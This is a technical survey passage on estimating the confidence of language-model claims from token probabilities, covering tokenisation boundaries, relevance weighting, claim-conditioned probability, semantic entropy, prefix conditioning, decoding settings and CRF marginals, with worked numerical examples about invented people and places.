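
Training on words also avoids errors in token labels. If the reference transcript splits "morning" into "mor" and "ning" and the recogniser writes "morn" and "ing", the word is right but a token-by-token comparison marks both pieces wrong. *Word-level confidence estimation for RNN transducers* (2021) gives the opposite case, in which a recogniser writes "son g" for "song" and every token counts as correct although the words are wrong.

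### Where a word begins and ends

Splitting a word into more tokens can raise the mean of its token probabilities without making the word more probable. Bakman and colleagues use the example of "Shakespeare", split into "Shake" and an almost certain "speare". With invented probabilities of 0.40 and 0.99 for the two tokens, the product is 0.396 and the minimum is 0.40, but the geometric mean is 0.63 and the arithmetic mean is 0.70. If the whole name were one token with a probability of 0.396, all four rules would give 0.396.

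Spaces cause a less visible problem. Most current tokenisers attach the space to the front of the next word, so a word's tokens do not show that the word has ended. Suppose a model gives "Lind" a probability of 0.60 and then gives "berg" 0.75. The product is 0.60 for "Lind" and 0.45 for "Lindberg", but 0.60 is the probability of any word that begins with the token "Lind". If all the other continuations start a new word, the probability of "Lind" on its own is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. The less likely surname gets the higher score because the span leaves out the next token, which shows whether the word has ended.

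Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, prove that uncorrected word scores can sum to more than 1. If a model is certain to write one token and then certain to extend it with another, the short word and the long word both score 1. Their own example is "I was a mat in France", where "mat" scores at least as high as the more plausible "matron", because "matron" starts with the same token. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same problem at about the same time, and both papers arrive at the same correction. Let $c$ be the text before the word $w$, and let $B$ be the total probability, after a given text, of all tokens that start a new word or end the output:

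$$p(w \mid c) = \left(\prod_i p_i\right) \cdot \frac{B(c\,w)}{B(c)}$$

The numerator requires the word to end where the span ends, and the denominator limits the comparison to continuations that start a new word after $c$. In a phrase of several words, each word's numerator cancels the next word's denominator, so only the two outer edges need a correction. The correction takes no extra run of the model, but it requires most of the distribution at both edges, which an interface that returns only the top 20 tokens may not provide.

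The analyst also has to decide what ends a word. Pimentel and Meister point out that if punctuation counts as a boundary, tokens that start with punctuation belong in $B$ too. Numbers can need the same care, since the token "12" may be the start of "120".

Both papers study how well models predict human reading, not how well they detect errors. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction significantly changed the measured quantities but did not change the conclusions of the earlier studies. Oh and Schuler expect the largest effect next to spaces to which the model assigns low probability, for instance where it assigns high probability to a comma instead.

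A string can also have several tokenisations. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cab", which can be tokenised in four ways with a vocabulary of "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all four tokenisations. The product of the token probabilities is the exact probability of one tokenisation, which makes it a lower bound on the probability of the text.

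The shortfall is usually small. In tests of two older models, GPT-2 and BLOOM, Chirkova and colleagues found that summing over tokenisations changed the log-likelihood by less than 0.5% in most cases, but by 1 to 2% on some data, including tweets, transcribed speech and Basque. The standard tokenisation had an estimated share of the probability above 99.9% for 90% of the roughly word-sized pieces they examined in Wikipedia text. The exceptions were rare words such as "temnospondyls". *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) also found that the standard tokenisation carries practically all the probability in most cases. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues add in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) that much of the remainder lies on sequences that differ from the standard one by a single split token. Computing the sum exactly is NP-hard, so in practice researchers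 estimate it by sampling. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models give a little probability to every non-standard sequence, so the usual scores of all strings can sum to less than 1.

It is safest to compute a confidence score from the tokens the model generated, because retokenising the saved text may produce a different sequence.

### Overlapping and scattered claims

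Every rule for combining token probabilities requires deciding which tokens belong to the span. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a request for "diners in the area". Human annotators marked "area" as the location, while the model marked "in the area" with a span probability of 0.87. Their evaluation counts this as an error because the span boundaries don't match, although few readers would mind the difference.

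Claims can also share tokens. "Marta Velin was born in 1931 in Graz" contains one claim about a year and another about a place, and both rely on "Marta Velin was born". With the probabilities given earlier, the tokens of the year claim multiply to 0.077 and those of the place claim to 0.15. Multiplying the two scores counts the shared tokens twice and gives 0.012, whereas the probability of writing the sentence up to "Graz" is 0.027. The 0.60 for "born" also lowers both scores, although it concerns neither the year nor the place.

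The place claim is scattered as well, since "in 1931" interrupts it. A product over tokens with a gap is not the probability of any string. The model gave "Graz" a probability of 0.50 after it had written "1931", so the score of 0.15 depends on that year but leaves out the year's probability. To get the probability of the place whatever the year, one would have to sum over all the years the model might have written. Scoring only the tokens that distinguish a claim from its alternatives, here "1931" and "Graz", is simpler, but someone has to pick those tokens.

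### Weighting tokens by relevance

Relevance weighting partly automates that choice. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, propose a method called SAR, which measures the relevance of a token by deleting it. One of their examples is the answer "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of mass to volume. "Density" carries the meaning, but "of" may contribute most of the uncertainty. For each token $z_i$ of an answer $s$ to a question $x$, a separate model compares the text with and without the token and returns a similarity $g$ between 0 and 1. The relevance and the resulting score are

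$$R_i = 1 - g(x \cup s,\; x \cup s \setminus \{z_i\}), \qquad \mathrm{TokenSAR} = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}\,(-\ln p_i)$$

TokenSAR is the negative logarithm of a weighted geometric mean of token probabilities, so high values indicate uncertainty. Duan and colleagues applied the relevance measure to answers from OPT-13B, an open model, and found that most tokens had little relevance but together accounted for most of the uncertainty.

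Reweighting the tokens added little by itself. Averaged over four chat models and two sets of questions, the AUROC was 0.678 for TokenSAR, 0.675 for the unweighted sum of negative log-probabilities and 0.644 for the length-normalised version. Comparing several sampled answers to the same question raised it more, to 0.727, and adding the token weights to that comparison gave 0.724. The combination did help with an older model, OPT-30B. On conversational questions, each method alone scored 0.723, and the two together scored 0.748.

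Bakman and colleagues' method, Meaning-Aware Response Scoring (MARS), is also a weighted geometric mean. In an answer of $L$ tokens, token $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_i}{2}$$

Half the weight is therefore equal for all tokens, and half depends on the importance $u_i$, which Bakman and colleagues compute as follows.

1. They divide the answer into phrases, so that "William Shakespeare" counts as one unit.
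2. They mask one phrase and pass the question, the full answer and the masked answer to a small model trained to judge whether an answer matches a reference.
3. If that model returns a match score of $o$, the phrase has a raw importance of $1 - o$.
4. A softmax function with a temperature of 0.01 turns the raw values into shares that sum to 1, and the tokens of each phrase split its share equally.

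At this temperature, a phrase whose raw importance is 0.05 higher than another's gets 148 times the other's share of the total importance, so a single phrase often gets nearly all of it. If the question is when Marta Velin was born and all the importance falls on "1931", the nine-token sentence has a MARS score of 0.36, compared with a geometric mean of 0.65. To avoid a separate model run for every phrase, Bakman and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter network that finds the phrases and estimates their importance in one pass.

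On three sets of short factual questions and five models, MARS improved AUROC over length-normalised likelihood by 0.028 on average and 0.058 at most. On medical questions, whose answers often take several sentences, the gain was only 0.005. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge back to their training data, uses MARS as a direct replacement for length-normalised likelihood.

Bakman and colleagues also tested different ways of dividing a phrase's importance weight among its tokens. For Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.702 without importance weights and 0.751 with the weight split equally. Giving all the weight to the most uncertain token in each phrase also produced 0.751, while giving it to the least uncertain token produced 0.699, slightly worse than no weighting. This fits the "Shakespeare" example, where nearly all the information is in the first token, and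 suggests that using the minimum token probability is reasonable within a short phrase.

SAR and MARS each score a whole answer, so they do not show which span is wrong. Their weights could help choose which spans to score, but MARS is designed for questions that a single phrase can answer. In a biography with dozens of facts, MARS might assign most of the importance to one phrase, and an error in any other phrase would affect the score little more than it affects ordinary perplexity.

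## Separating doubt about the fact from doubt about the wording

Relevance weights change how much each token counts, but not its probability. A token can have a low probability even when the model gives almost no probability to any conflicting fact. After "Her father was a", for example, a model might split its probability between "doctor" and "physician", which mean the same thing, or between "doctor" and "well-known", which would begin a different statement. Neither split suggests that he had another profession.

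### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the first half of this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice questions, where the simplest method is to pick the option to which the model gives the highest probability. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may give much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is also right but not on the list. Because the probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, this leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" can end up as the most probable option. Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

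*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) turns the effect into a quantity. For each option $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings with the same meaning, including $\ell$ itself. The amount of competition is the probability that the unlisted synonyms take:

$$\sum_{\ell} \big(p(G_\ell \mid x) - p(\ell \mid x)\big)$$

Competition between wordings can't change the model's choice if all the strings outside the list of options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If the top two get 0.55 and 0.30, the gap is 0.25 and only 0.15 is left, so the first option wins however that 0.15 is divided. But the model's total probability for the first answer, in any wording, could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.70. A confidence score can therefore be too low even when counting other wordings wouldn't change the choice.

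Holtzman and colleagues' remedy divides an option's probability by the probability it would have after a short generic prompt such as "the answer is:", so that a rare phrase is not ranked low just for being rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a set of everyday-knowledge questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a task of choosing how a passage continues. The remedy also requires a list of options, which running text does not provide.

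### Claim-conditioned probability

A method for running text has to find the alternatives itself. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) take them from the model's distribution at each word, where they distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Claim-type uncertainty is about what kind of information to give next, such as a graduation year or a field of study. Surface-form uncertainty is about wording, and claim uncertainty is about the information itself, such as which year. They argue that only claim uncertainty matters for fact-checking, and they designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to measure it alone.

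The derivation starts from the probability of a word's meaning, given the text before it and the type of claim being made:

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = P(\text{meaning} \mid x_{<j}, \text{type}) = \frac{P(\text{meaning},\ \text{type} \mid x_{<j})}{P(\text{type} \mid x_{<j})}$$

Here $x_j$ is the word at position $j$ and $x_{<j}$ is the text before it. Fadeeva and colleagues assume that each meaning belongs to only one claim type, so the numerator reduces to the probability of the meaning, which is the sum of the probabilities of all words that would express it. The denominator sums the probabilities of all words that would make a claim of the same type.

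An entailment model determines which words belong in each sum. It is a small classifier that classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

1. Take the $K$ most probable words at the position, normally ten. Where a word consists of several tokens, a search over likely continuations completes it.
2. Put each alternative in place of the word the model wrote, and compare the two versions with the entailment model.
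3. If the new version implies the original, count the alternative as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, count it as a different claim of the same type. If it does neither, ignore it.
4. Divide the probability of the same-meaning group $M$ (which includes the original word) by the probability of that group and the contradicting group $C$ together:

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} p(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in M \cup C} p(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

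5. Give function words such as "the" and "was" a score of 1, and multiply the scores of all words in the claim. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the claim's uncertainty.

Suppose a model writes about the invented painter: "Her father was a doctor. The family left Graz in 1938." The table shows made-up probabilities at three of the words.

| Word written | Same meaning | Contradicts it | Different statement | CCP |
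|---|---|---|---|---|
| father (0.25) | none | none | first (0.35), work (0.25), paintings (0.15) | 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.00 |
| doctor (0.35) | physician (0.25) | lawyer (0.05) | well-known (0.20), member (0.15) | 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92 |
| 1938 (0.45) | none | 1939 (0.35), 1940 (0.20) | none | 0.45 / 1.00 = 0.45 |

Suppose "family", "left" and "Graz" each have a probability of 0.90 and no contradicting alternatives. Multiplying the probabilities of all words except function words gives 0.09 for the claim about the father's profession and 0.33 for the claim about the departure, so a reader would check the profession first. CCP gives 0.92 for the profession and 0.45 for the departure, so the reader would check the year of departure first.

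Discarding claim-type uncertainty can hide a sign that the model lacks knowledge. Suppose a model writes "She won" with a probability of 0.05 for "won", because its training data hardly mention a prize. If every alternative starts an unrelated statement, CCP still gives "won" a score of 1. The rule for function words can also hide errors. Fadeeva and colleagues took their list of these words from NLTK, a software library, and it includes "not", "before" and "after". If a model writes "before the war" where "after the war" would be right, the wrong word can't lower the score.

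### Results on biographies

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split the biographies into short claims and matched each claim to words in the text. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia, then labelled the English claims as supported or not. The four models that wrote in English are all old by now. The AUROCs for detecting unsupported claims were:

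| Model | CCP | Span product | Span perplexity | Maximum token entropy | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The last column shows P(True), the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the claim is true. CCP had the highest AUROC for every model, by 0.04 to 0.07, but even at 0.71 it ranks many false claims as less uncertain than true ones. The AUROCs also seem to pool claims from all the biographies, so part of the result may come from telling easy subjects from hard ones. GPT-3.5-turbo is a harder test for CCP because OpenAI exposed only five alternatives per position.

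Two people also labelled 100 of Vicuna's claims by hand. On these, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the span product and 0.65 for span perplexity. FactScore reached only 0.72, even though it uses Wikipedia. The sample contained about 30 unsupported claims, so an AUROC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.05, and CCP's lead over FactScore could be due to chance. FactScore's labels matched the human labels on 77.2% of the claims, so its labels in the larger test were also noisy.

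Fadeeva and colleagues then varied the parts of the method on Vicuna's biographies:

- Multiplying the word scores gave an AUROC of 0.66. The geometric and arithmetic means gave 0.65 and the minimum 0.64, all within the reported margin of 0.03.
- Using five alternatives instead of ten lowered the AUROC by 0.02, and using more than eight did not help.
- Scoring function words like any others lowered it from 0.66 to 0.63. For the plain span product, setting them to 1 made almost no difference (0.59 against 0.60).
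- The entailment model did best when it saw only the earlier words of the same claim. With the whole sentence up to that point, the AUROC dropped to 0.59, because the shared context led the model to judge too many alternatives as implying the original.

The choice of rule for combining words therefore mattered less than what went into each word's score.

### Comparisons in later work

CCP has mostly kept its lead over other scores that need no training, but the size of the lead varies. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), by a team that overlaps with Fadeeva's, repeated the biography test with five combinations of model and language. For Mistral 7B in English, CCP had an AUROC of 0.74, the span product 0.65 and span perplexity 0.62. CCP was also ahead in Arabic and Russian, and in Chinese it tied with P(True) at 0.61. The benchmark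 also tested a score related to Holtzman and colleagues' remedy, which compares the tokens' probabilities with and without the prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) compared methods on claims about eight subjects, including cities, films and inventions. CCP was best or tied for best among the untrained scores on all eight subjects, but small classifiers trained on labelled claims did better.

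CCP's lead was smaller in *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 4,873 short answers in English, French, German and Spanish from four small open models, and a simple program split them into claims at function words and punctuation. CCP had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.737 for token entropy and 0.732 for token probability. The researchers left function words out of every score and found that multiplying the token values worked best for every method. In a stricter test, which required 80% of the flagged claims to be wrong, the best method flagged 23.5% of the wrong claims.

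On *HalluEntity* (2025), a set of biographies with labels for single names, dates and phrases, CCP and plain log-probability both had an AUROC of 0.57, though CCP had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.25 against 0.17). This is a weak test of CCP, which depends on the model's alternatives at each word. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the probabilities came from Llama 3 8B, whose alternatives may differ from ChatGPT's.

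Estimates of how much time CCP adds to text generation differ widely. Fadeeva and colleagues measured about 8%, or 3% with a smaller entailment model that worked equally well. *MUCH* reports 124%. Hardware and batching probably explain part of the difference.

To reduce computation, the same group replaced the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia in *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026). In their example, a model priced a product at $1,699. After "$1,", it gave high probability to both "699" and "499", which contradict each other. Later, after the word "with", it divided its probability between "an" and "the", which don't contradict each other. To tell these cases apart, the method looks up the tokens that most often appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia. Candidates with the same neighbours can usually replace one another in a sentence, so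 the method treats them as contradicting. It then computes an entropy that is high only if the probability is spread over several tokens that contradict each other.

CCP had the best overall AUROC across 16 models and four languages. The new method took 5.6% of the generation time on a CPU, while versions of CCP with a comparable AUROC took 46% on a GPU. The new method was also more precise on the claims it ranked as most doubtful, with an average precision of 78% against CCP's 69% up to the point where each had found a fifth of the errors. Adding the contradiction scores to token probabilities raised the area under the precision-recall curve only from 0.452 to 0.476, so most of the signal came from the spread of probability.

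### Semantic entropy for single claims

CCP changes one word at a time, so it misses rewordings that start differently. "Born in 1931" and "born during the winter of 1931" state the same year, but an entailment model that sees only "born during" has nothing to compare with "in". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by comparing complete answers. They sample several answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups:

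$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested sentence-length answers to factual and mathematical questions across 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the strings themselves. Both measures used sampled answers from the same models, so the gain is good evidence that differences in wording add noise to a confidence score.

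A biography makes many claims, and sampling a sentence again does not test any particular one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentence often turned to another topic, such as family instead of profession. This is the claim-type uncertainty that CCP removes by ignoring neutral alternatives. They remove it by asking questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into single claims.
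2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. An entailment model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning. The procedure then computes the entropy for each question and averages the six values.

If three of the four answers to "When was Velin born?" give 1931 and one gives 1934, the entropy is 0.56. If all four give 1931, the entropy is zero, even if they are worded differently.

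Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 little-known people, 45 of them false. It had a higher AUROC than two methods that ask the model whether a claim is true. It also worked without token probabilities, which GPT-4 did not provide at the time. But each claim requires 18 extra answers, or about 130 for an average biography in this set, plus the calls to write the questions and compare the answers. The only new text CCP needs from the model is the completed alternative words.

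Farquhar and colleagues report that badly aimed questions caused most of the procedure's errors. Grouping can also fail. In a test on single questions, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly signalled doubt. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Methods that turn each claim into questions did substantially worse than methods that compare the claim with other complete responses to the same prompt. The best AUROC for claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and the subject.

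### Confidently held false beliefs

Semantic entropy targets confabulations, Farquhar and colleagues' term for wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. The term does not cover errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. If every sample repeats the misconception, all the answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero.

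CCP misses the same errors. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to 1931 as Velin's year of birth and only 0.03 to the correct year, 1934. The CCP is also 0.97, because there are no synonyms to add and no neutral alternatives to remove. The probability that three new answers all repeat 1931 is about 0.91, and more samples would only estimate the 0.97 more precisely. Removing doubt about wording can even make such an error harder to find, because it raises the scores of both true and false claims when the model's only doubt is about how to phrase them.

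A model can also be confidently wrong about something it answers correctly elsewhere. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied hallucinations, or false statements, on questions whose answers the model demonstrably knew. In one test of a Mistral model, about 20% of these hallucinations had a probability above 0.5, the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Some had both high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of such errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Correct answers were more certain on average, but many had low certainty, so moving the cut-off to catch more confident errors would also flag more correct answers.

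## What it means that a span's probability is conditional on earlier text

A model can also assign a high probability to a span because of what it has just written. Every token probability is conditional on the prefix, whether the prefix is right or wrong, and so is a span score computed from those probabilities. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 7B, a small open model. Asked for the most widely spoken language that is not an official language of the United States, the model began its answer with "Spanish", which is wrong. That token had a low probability, but all the later ones had high probabilities, so a score for the later part of the answer does not reflect the uncertainty about "Spanish".

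Write $s$ for the span and $z$ for the output between the prompt $x$ and the span, so that the conditional span probability is $p(s \mid x, z)$. The marginal span probability averages over everything the model might have written in place of $z$:

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(s \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers a question about an invented gallery with a sentence such as "The gallery opened in Paris in 1901." It writes "Paris" with a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" with a probability of 0.4. The probability of "1901" is 0.95 after "Paris" and 0.10 after "Lyon". These numbers give four possible outcomes:

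| City | 1901 | Another year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Lyon | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

If the model writes "Paris" and then "1901", the year has a conditional probability of 0.95. If it writes "Lyon" first, the year's conditional probability is 0.10. Its marginal probability is 0.61 in both cases. Restarting the model many times from the prompt will produce 1901 in about 61% of the answers, while restarting it just after "Paris" will produce 1901 in about 95%.

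### Which probability fits which claim

The marginal probability suits a claim that stands alone, such as the year the gallery opened. If the reader has not checked "Paris", the 0.95 is a poor measure of how strongly the model favours 1901, because most of that confidence depends on the city being right. Once the reader has confirmed the city, the outcomes with "Lyon" no longer matter and 0.95 is the better number.

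Some claims depend logically on an earlier one. Suppose the next sentence is "The city's mayor at the time was Moreau", and "Moreau" has a probability of 0.90 after "Paris" and 0.01 after "Lyon". The marginal probability of "Moreau" is only 0.54 because it also covers the answers that say "Lyon", which had a different mayor. The conditional probability, 0.90, is the right one for the claim that Moreau was mayor of Paris. The larger claim, that the gallery opened in Paris while Moreau was mayor there, requires multiplying the probability of "Paris" by that conditional probability, which gives 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54.

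Vazhentsev and colleagues write a similar sum for truth instead of text. They imagine a model that writes only the tokens "true" and "false", each depending only on the token before it. With $T$ for true and $F$ for false, the chance that step $i$ is true is

$$P(T_i) = P(T_i \mid T_{i-1})\,P(T_{i-1}) + P(T_i \mid F_{i-1})\,\big(1 - P(T_{i-1})\big)$$

One paper argues that a language model provides only $P(T_i \mid T_{i-1})$, the chance of being right if the preceding text is right, because it continues as if everything so far were correct. It doesn't provide the chance of being right after a mistake, so the paper uses a small regression model trained to estimate it.

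A marginal over texts does not by itself give the probability that a claim is true. In the gallery example, the probability that the model would write "Lyon" is not the probability that "Paris" is false. Like semantic entropy, the marginal also misses errors that the model makes consistently.

### Later text does not change an earlier score

The score of "Paris" depends only on the text before it, so it stays at 0.60 even if the next sentence is "In fact, the gallery opened in Lyon".

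This discards information. By the table, 93% of the answers that give 1901 name Paris (0.57 out of 0.61), compared with 8% of the answers that give another year (0.03 out of 0.39). "Paris" followed by another year should therefore look much more doubtful than "Paris" followed by "1901". Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

$$p(z \mid x, s) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, z)}{p(s \mid x)}$$

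Using it requires substituting each alternative city and having the model score the rest of the sentence again. That is practical for two cities, but not for every token of a long answer. The method also works badly if the rest of the text fits only one alternative. A mention of the Seine would count against Lyon even if the model had mentioned it only because it had already written the wrong city.

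The order of the facts therefore affects which of them looks doubtful. With the city first, "Paris" scores 0.60 and "1901" scores 0.95. If the model wrote the year first and kept the same probabilities for the four outcomes, "1901" would score 0.61 and "Paris" 0.93. The joint probability of the pair is the same in either order.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

Conditioning matters most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning has often stated the answer already, so the answer tokens mostly repeat earlier text. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, and explains that reasoning that ends in "therefore the answer should be: C" strongly biases the probability of the final "C".

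Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. On visual mathematics problems, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason first raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%. But the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of the product of the answer's token probabilities fell from 0.432 to 0.219, so the product became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. The length of the reasoning does not seem to have caused the rise, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

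They also tested the explanation directly. They took 3,900 cases where the reasoning on general-knowledge questions contained the predicted answer, masked every mention of it, and scored the same answer again. The PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without any reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is strong evidence that the answer's presence in the prefix inflates its score, at least for short answers that can be found by exact matching.

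Welch and colleagues then compared these scores with the agreement among ten sampled responses. The share of samples that reach a given answer estimates that answer's marginal probability over all the reasoning the model might have written. With reasoning, the PRR of this share rose on three of the four datasets, including from 0.345 to 0.684 on the mathematics problems. On the fourth, which asks for the breed of a cat or dog, it fell from 0.525 to 0.264, and reasoning did not improve accuracy either.

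Ten samples cost ten times as much text. A cheaper approximation comes from Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*. They start from the same sum over all possible reasoning, which is far too large to compute, and reduce it in three steps:

1. Starting from the answer, they use the model's attention weights (which indicate how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction) to trace back to the most influential tokens in the reasoning.
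2. They keep at most ten of these, preferring tokens that resemble the answer in the model's output scores.
3. They replace one token at a time with any alternative whose probability exceeds 0.01, and add up the probabilities of the resulting versions. On average there are only seven versions, including the original.

The sum covers only close variants of the reasoning the model wrote. If that reasoning states its conclusion several times, changing one token leaves the other statements in place, so the method probably removes only part of the inflation.

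Another option is to score the reasoning along with the answer. In mathematics, Ma and colleagues found that whole-solution scores had a lower ECE than scores from answer tokens alone for every model and dataset they tested, although some confidence intervals overlapped. Whole-solution scores reflect uncertainty at earlier steps but do not show which step it came from.

### Temperature, truncation and a second model

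All the probabilities so far come from the model's unmodified distribution. Most systems change that distribution before they pick a token. Temperature $\tau$ replaces each probability $p(v)$ with

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{u} p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

so values below 1 favour the likeliest tokens and values above 1 spread the probability more evenly. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) remarks that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. At $\tau = 0.5$, with a single alternative year, the conditional probability of "1901" after "Paris" rises from 0.95 to 0.997 and the marginal from 0.61 to 0.69. Nothing about the gallery or the model's training has changed.

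Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.8, both cities remain, but only "1901" can follow "Paris" and only the other year can follow "Lyon". The conditional probability of "1901" after "Paris" is then 1, while its marginal probability is 0.60.

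These changes apply at every token, so rescaling a finished span score gives the wrong number. Ansari (2026) makes this point in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models choose "random" integers, some of which take several tokens. In the gallery example, squaring the four outcome probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.71 for "Paris" with "1901". Applying a temperature of 0.5 at each step gives the correct value, 0.69, but requires the whole distribution at each position.

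Software differs in which probabilities it reports. By default, vLLM, a program for running open models, returns log-probabilities from before temperature and penalties are applied, but a setting switches to the values after all processing. An engineer who samples at $\tau = 0.5$ would see 0.95 under the default setting, although the system writes "1901" after "Paris" 99.7% of the time. The processed value is the probability that the system will write the token, but the unprocessed value is easier to compare across sampling settings.

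The size of the scores can change without affecting their ranking. *TokUR* reports that a higher temperature clearly raised one component of its token uncertainty on mathematics problems, but it detected wrong answers about as well as before. Larger changes to the decoding method can make the ranking worse. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested nine decoding methods that involve no random sampling. On trivia questions, Llama 2 7B's answers had an average negative log-likelihood of 8.4 and a PRR of 0.63 when the model always took the most likely token. Diverse beam search, which penalises candidates for resembling each other, had an average of 1,752, far too large to be an ordinary negative log-likelihood for a short answer, but its PRR was still 0.64. Contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that the main model rates higher than a weaker model does,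 had an average of 63 and a PRR of only 0.16. On translation, however, contrastive decoding had a higher PRR than always taking the most likely token.

When a second model scores the text, the result is the probability that it would continue the first model's prefix with that span, though it might rarely have written that prefix itself. This conditional score can still be useful as a separate assessment, but it does not measure the first model's uncertainty. Calculating the span's marginal probability under the second model would require weighting prefixes by that model's own probabilities. Even one model can give slightly different probabilities on different machines. Ansari ran identical weights on two combinations of hardware and software, with different number formats. In the median case, about 1.7% of the probability would have had to move to make the two distributions match, and the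 most likely integer was the same in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons.

### Exact marginals in conditional random fields

Older systems for extracting information could compute span marginals exactly. Culotta and McCallum (2004), in *Confidence Estimation for Information Extraction*, used a linear-chain conditional random field, a model that gives each word of an existing text a label such as "job title" or "city". Its score for a sequence of labels is built from terms that involve only two neighbouring labels and the input text. To continue a sequence, the algorithm needs to know only the latest label, so it can merge all the earlier sequences that end in the same label into one running total:

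$$\alpha_{t+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} \alpha_t(s')\, \exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(s', s, o, t)\Big)$$

Here $o$ is the input text, $s'$ and $s$ are neighbouring labels, the $f_k$ are features of the text and labels, and the $\lambda_k$ are learned weights. Adding up the totals at the last word gives $Z$, the weight of all possible labellings. To score a field, Culotta and McCallum repeat the calculation but give zero weight to every labelling that contradicts the field, including those in which the field continues for another word. This gives a smaller total $Z'$, and the exact marginal probability of the field is $Z'/Z$. Because $Z'$ sums over different labels after the field as well as before it, later words can change an earlier field's score.

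In a test on 2,187 contact records with 25 types of field, the exact marginal probability of a field had a correlation of 0.573 with whether the field was correct. The product of the separate marginals of the field's words, which treats the words as independent, had a correlation of 0.418. When fields were ranked by these scores, the average precision was 0.976 for the exact marginal and 0.912 for the product, compared with 0.858 for random scores.

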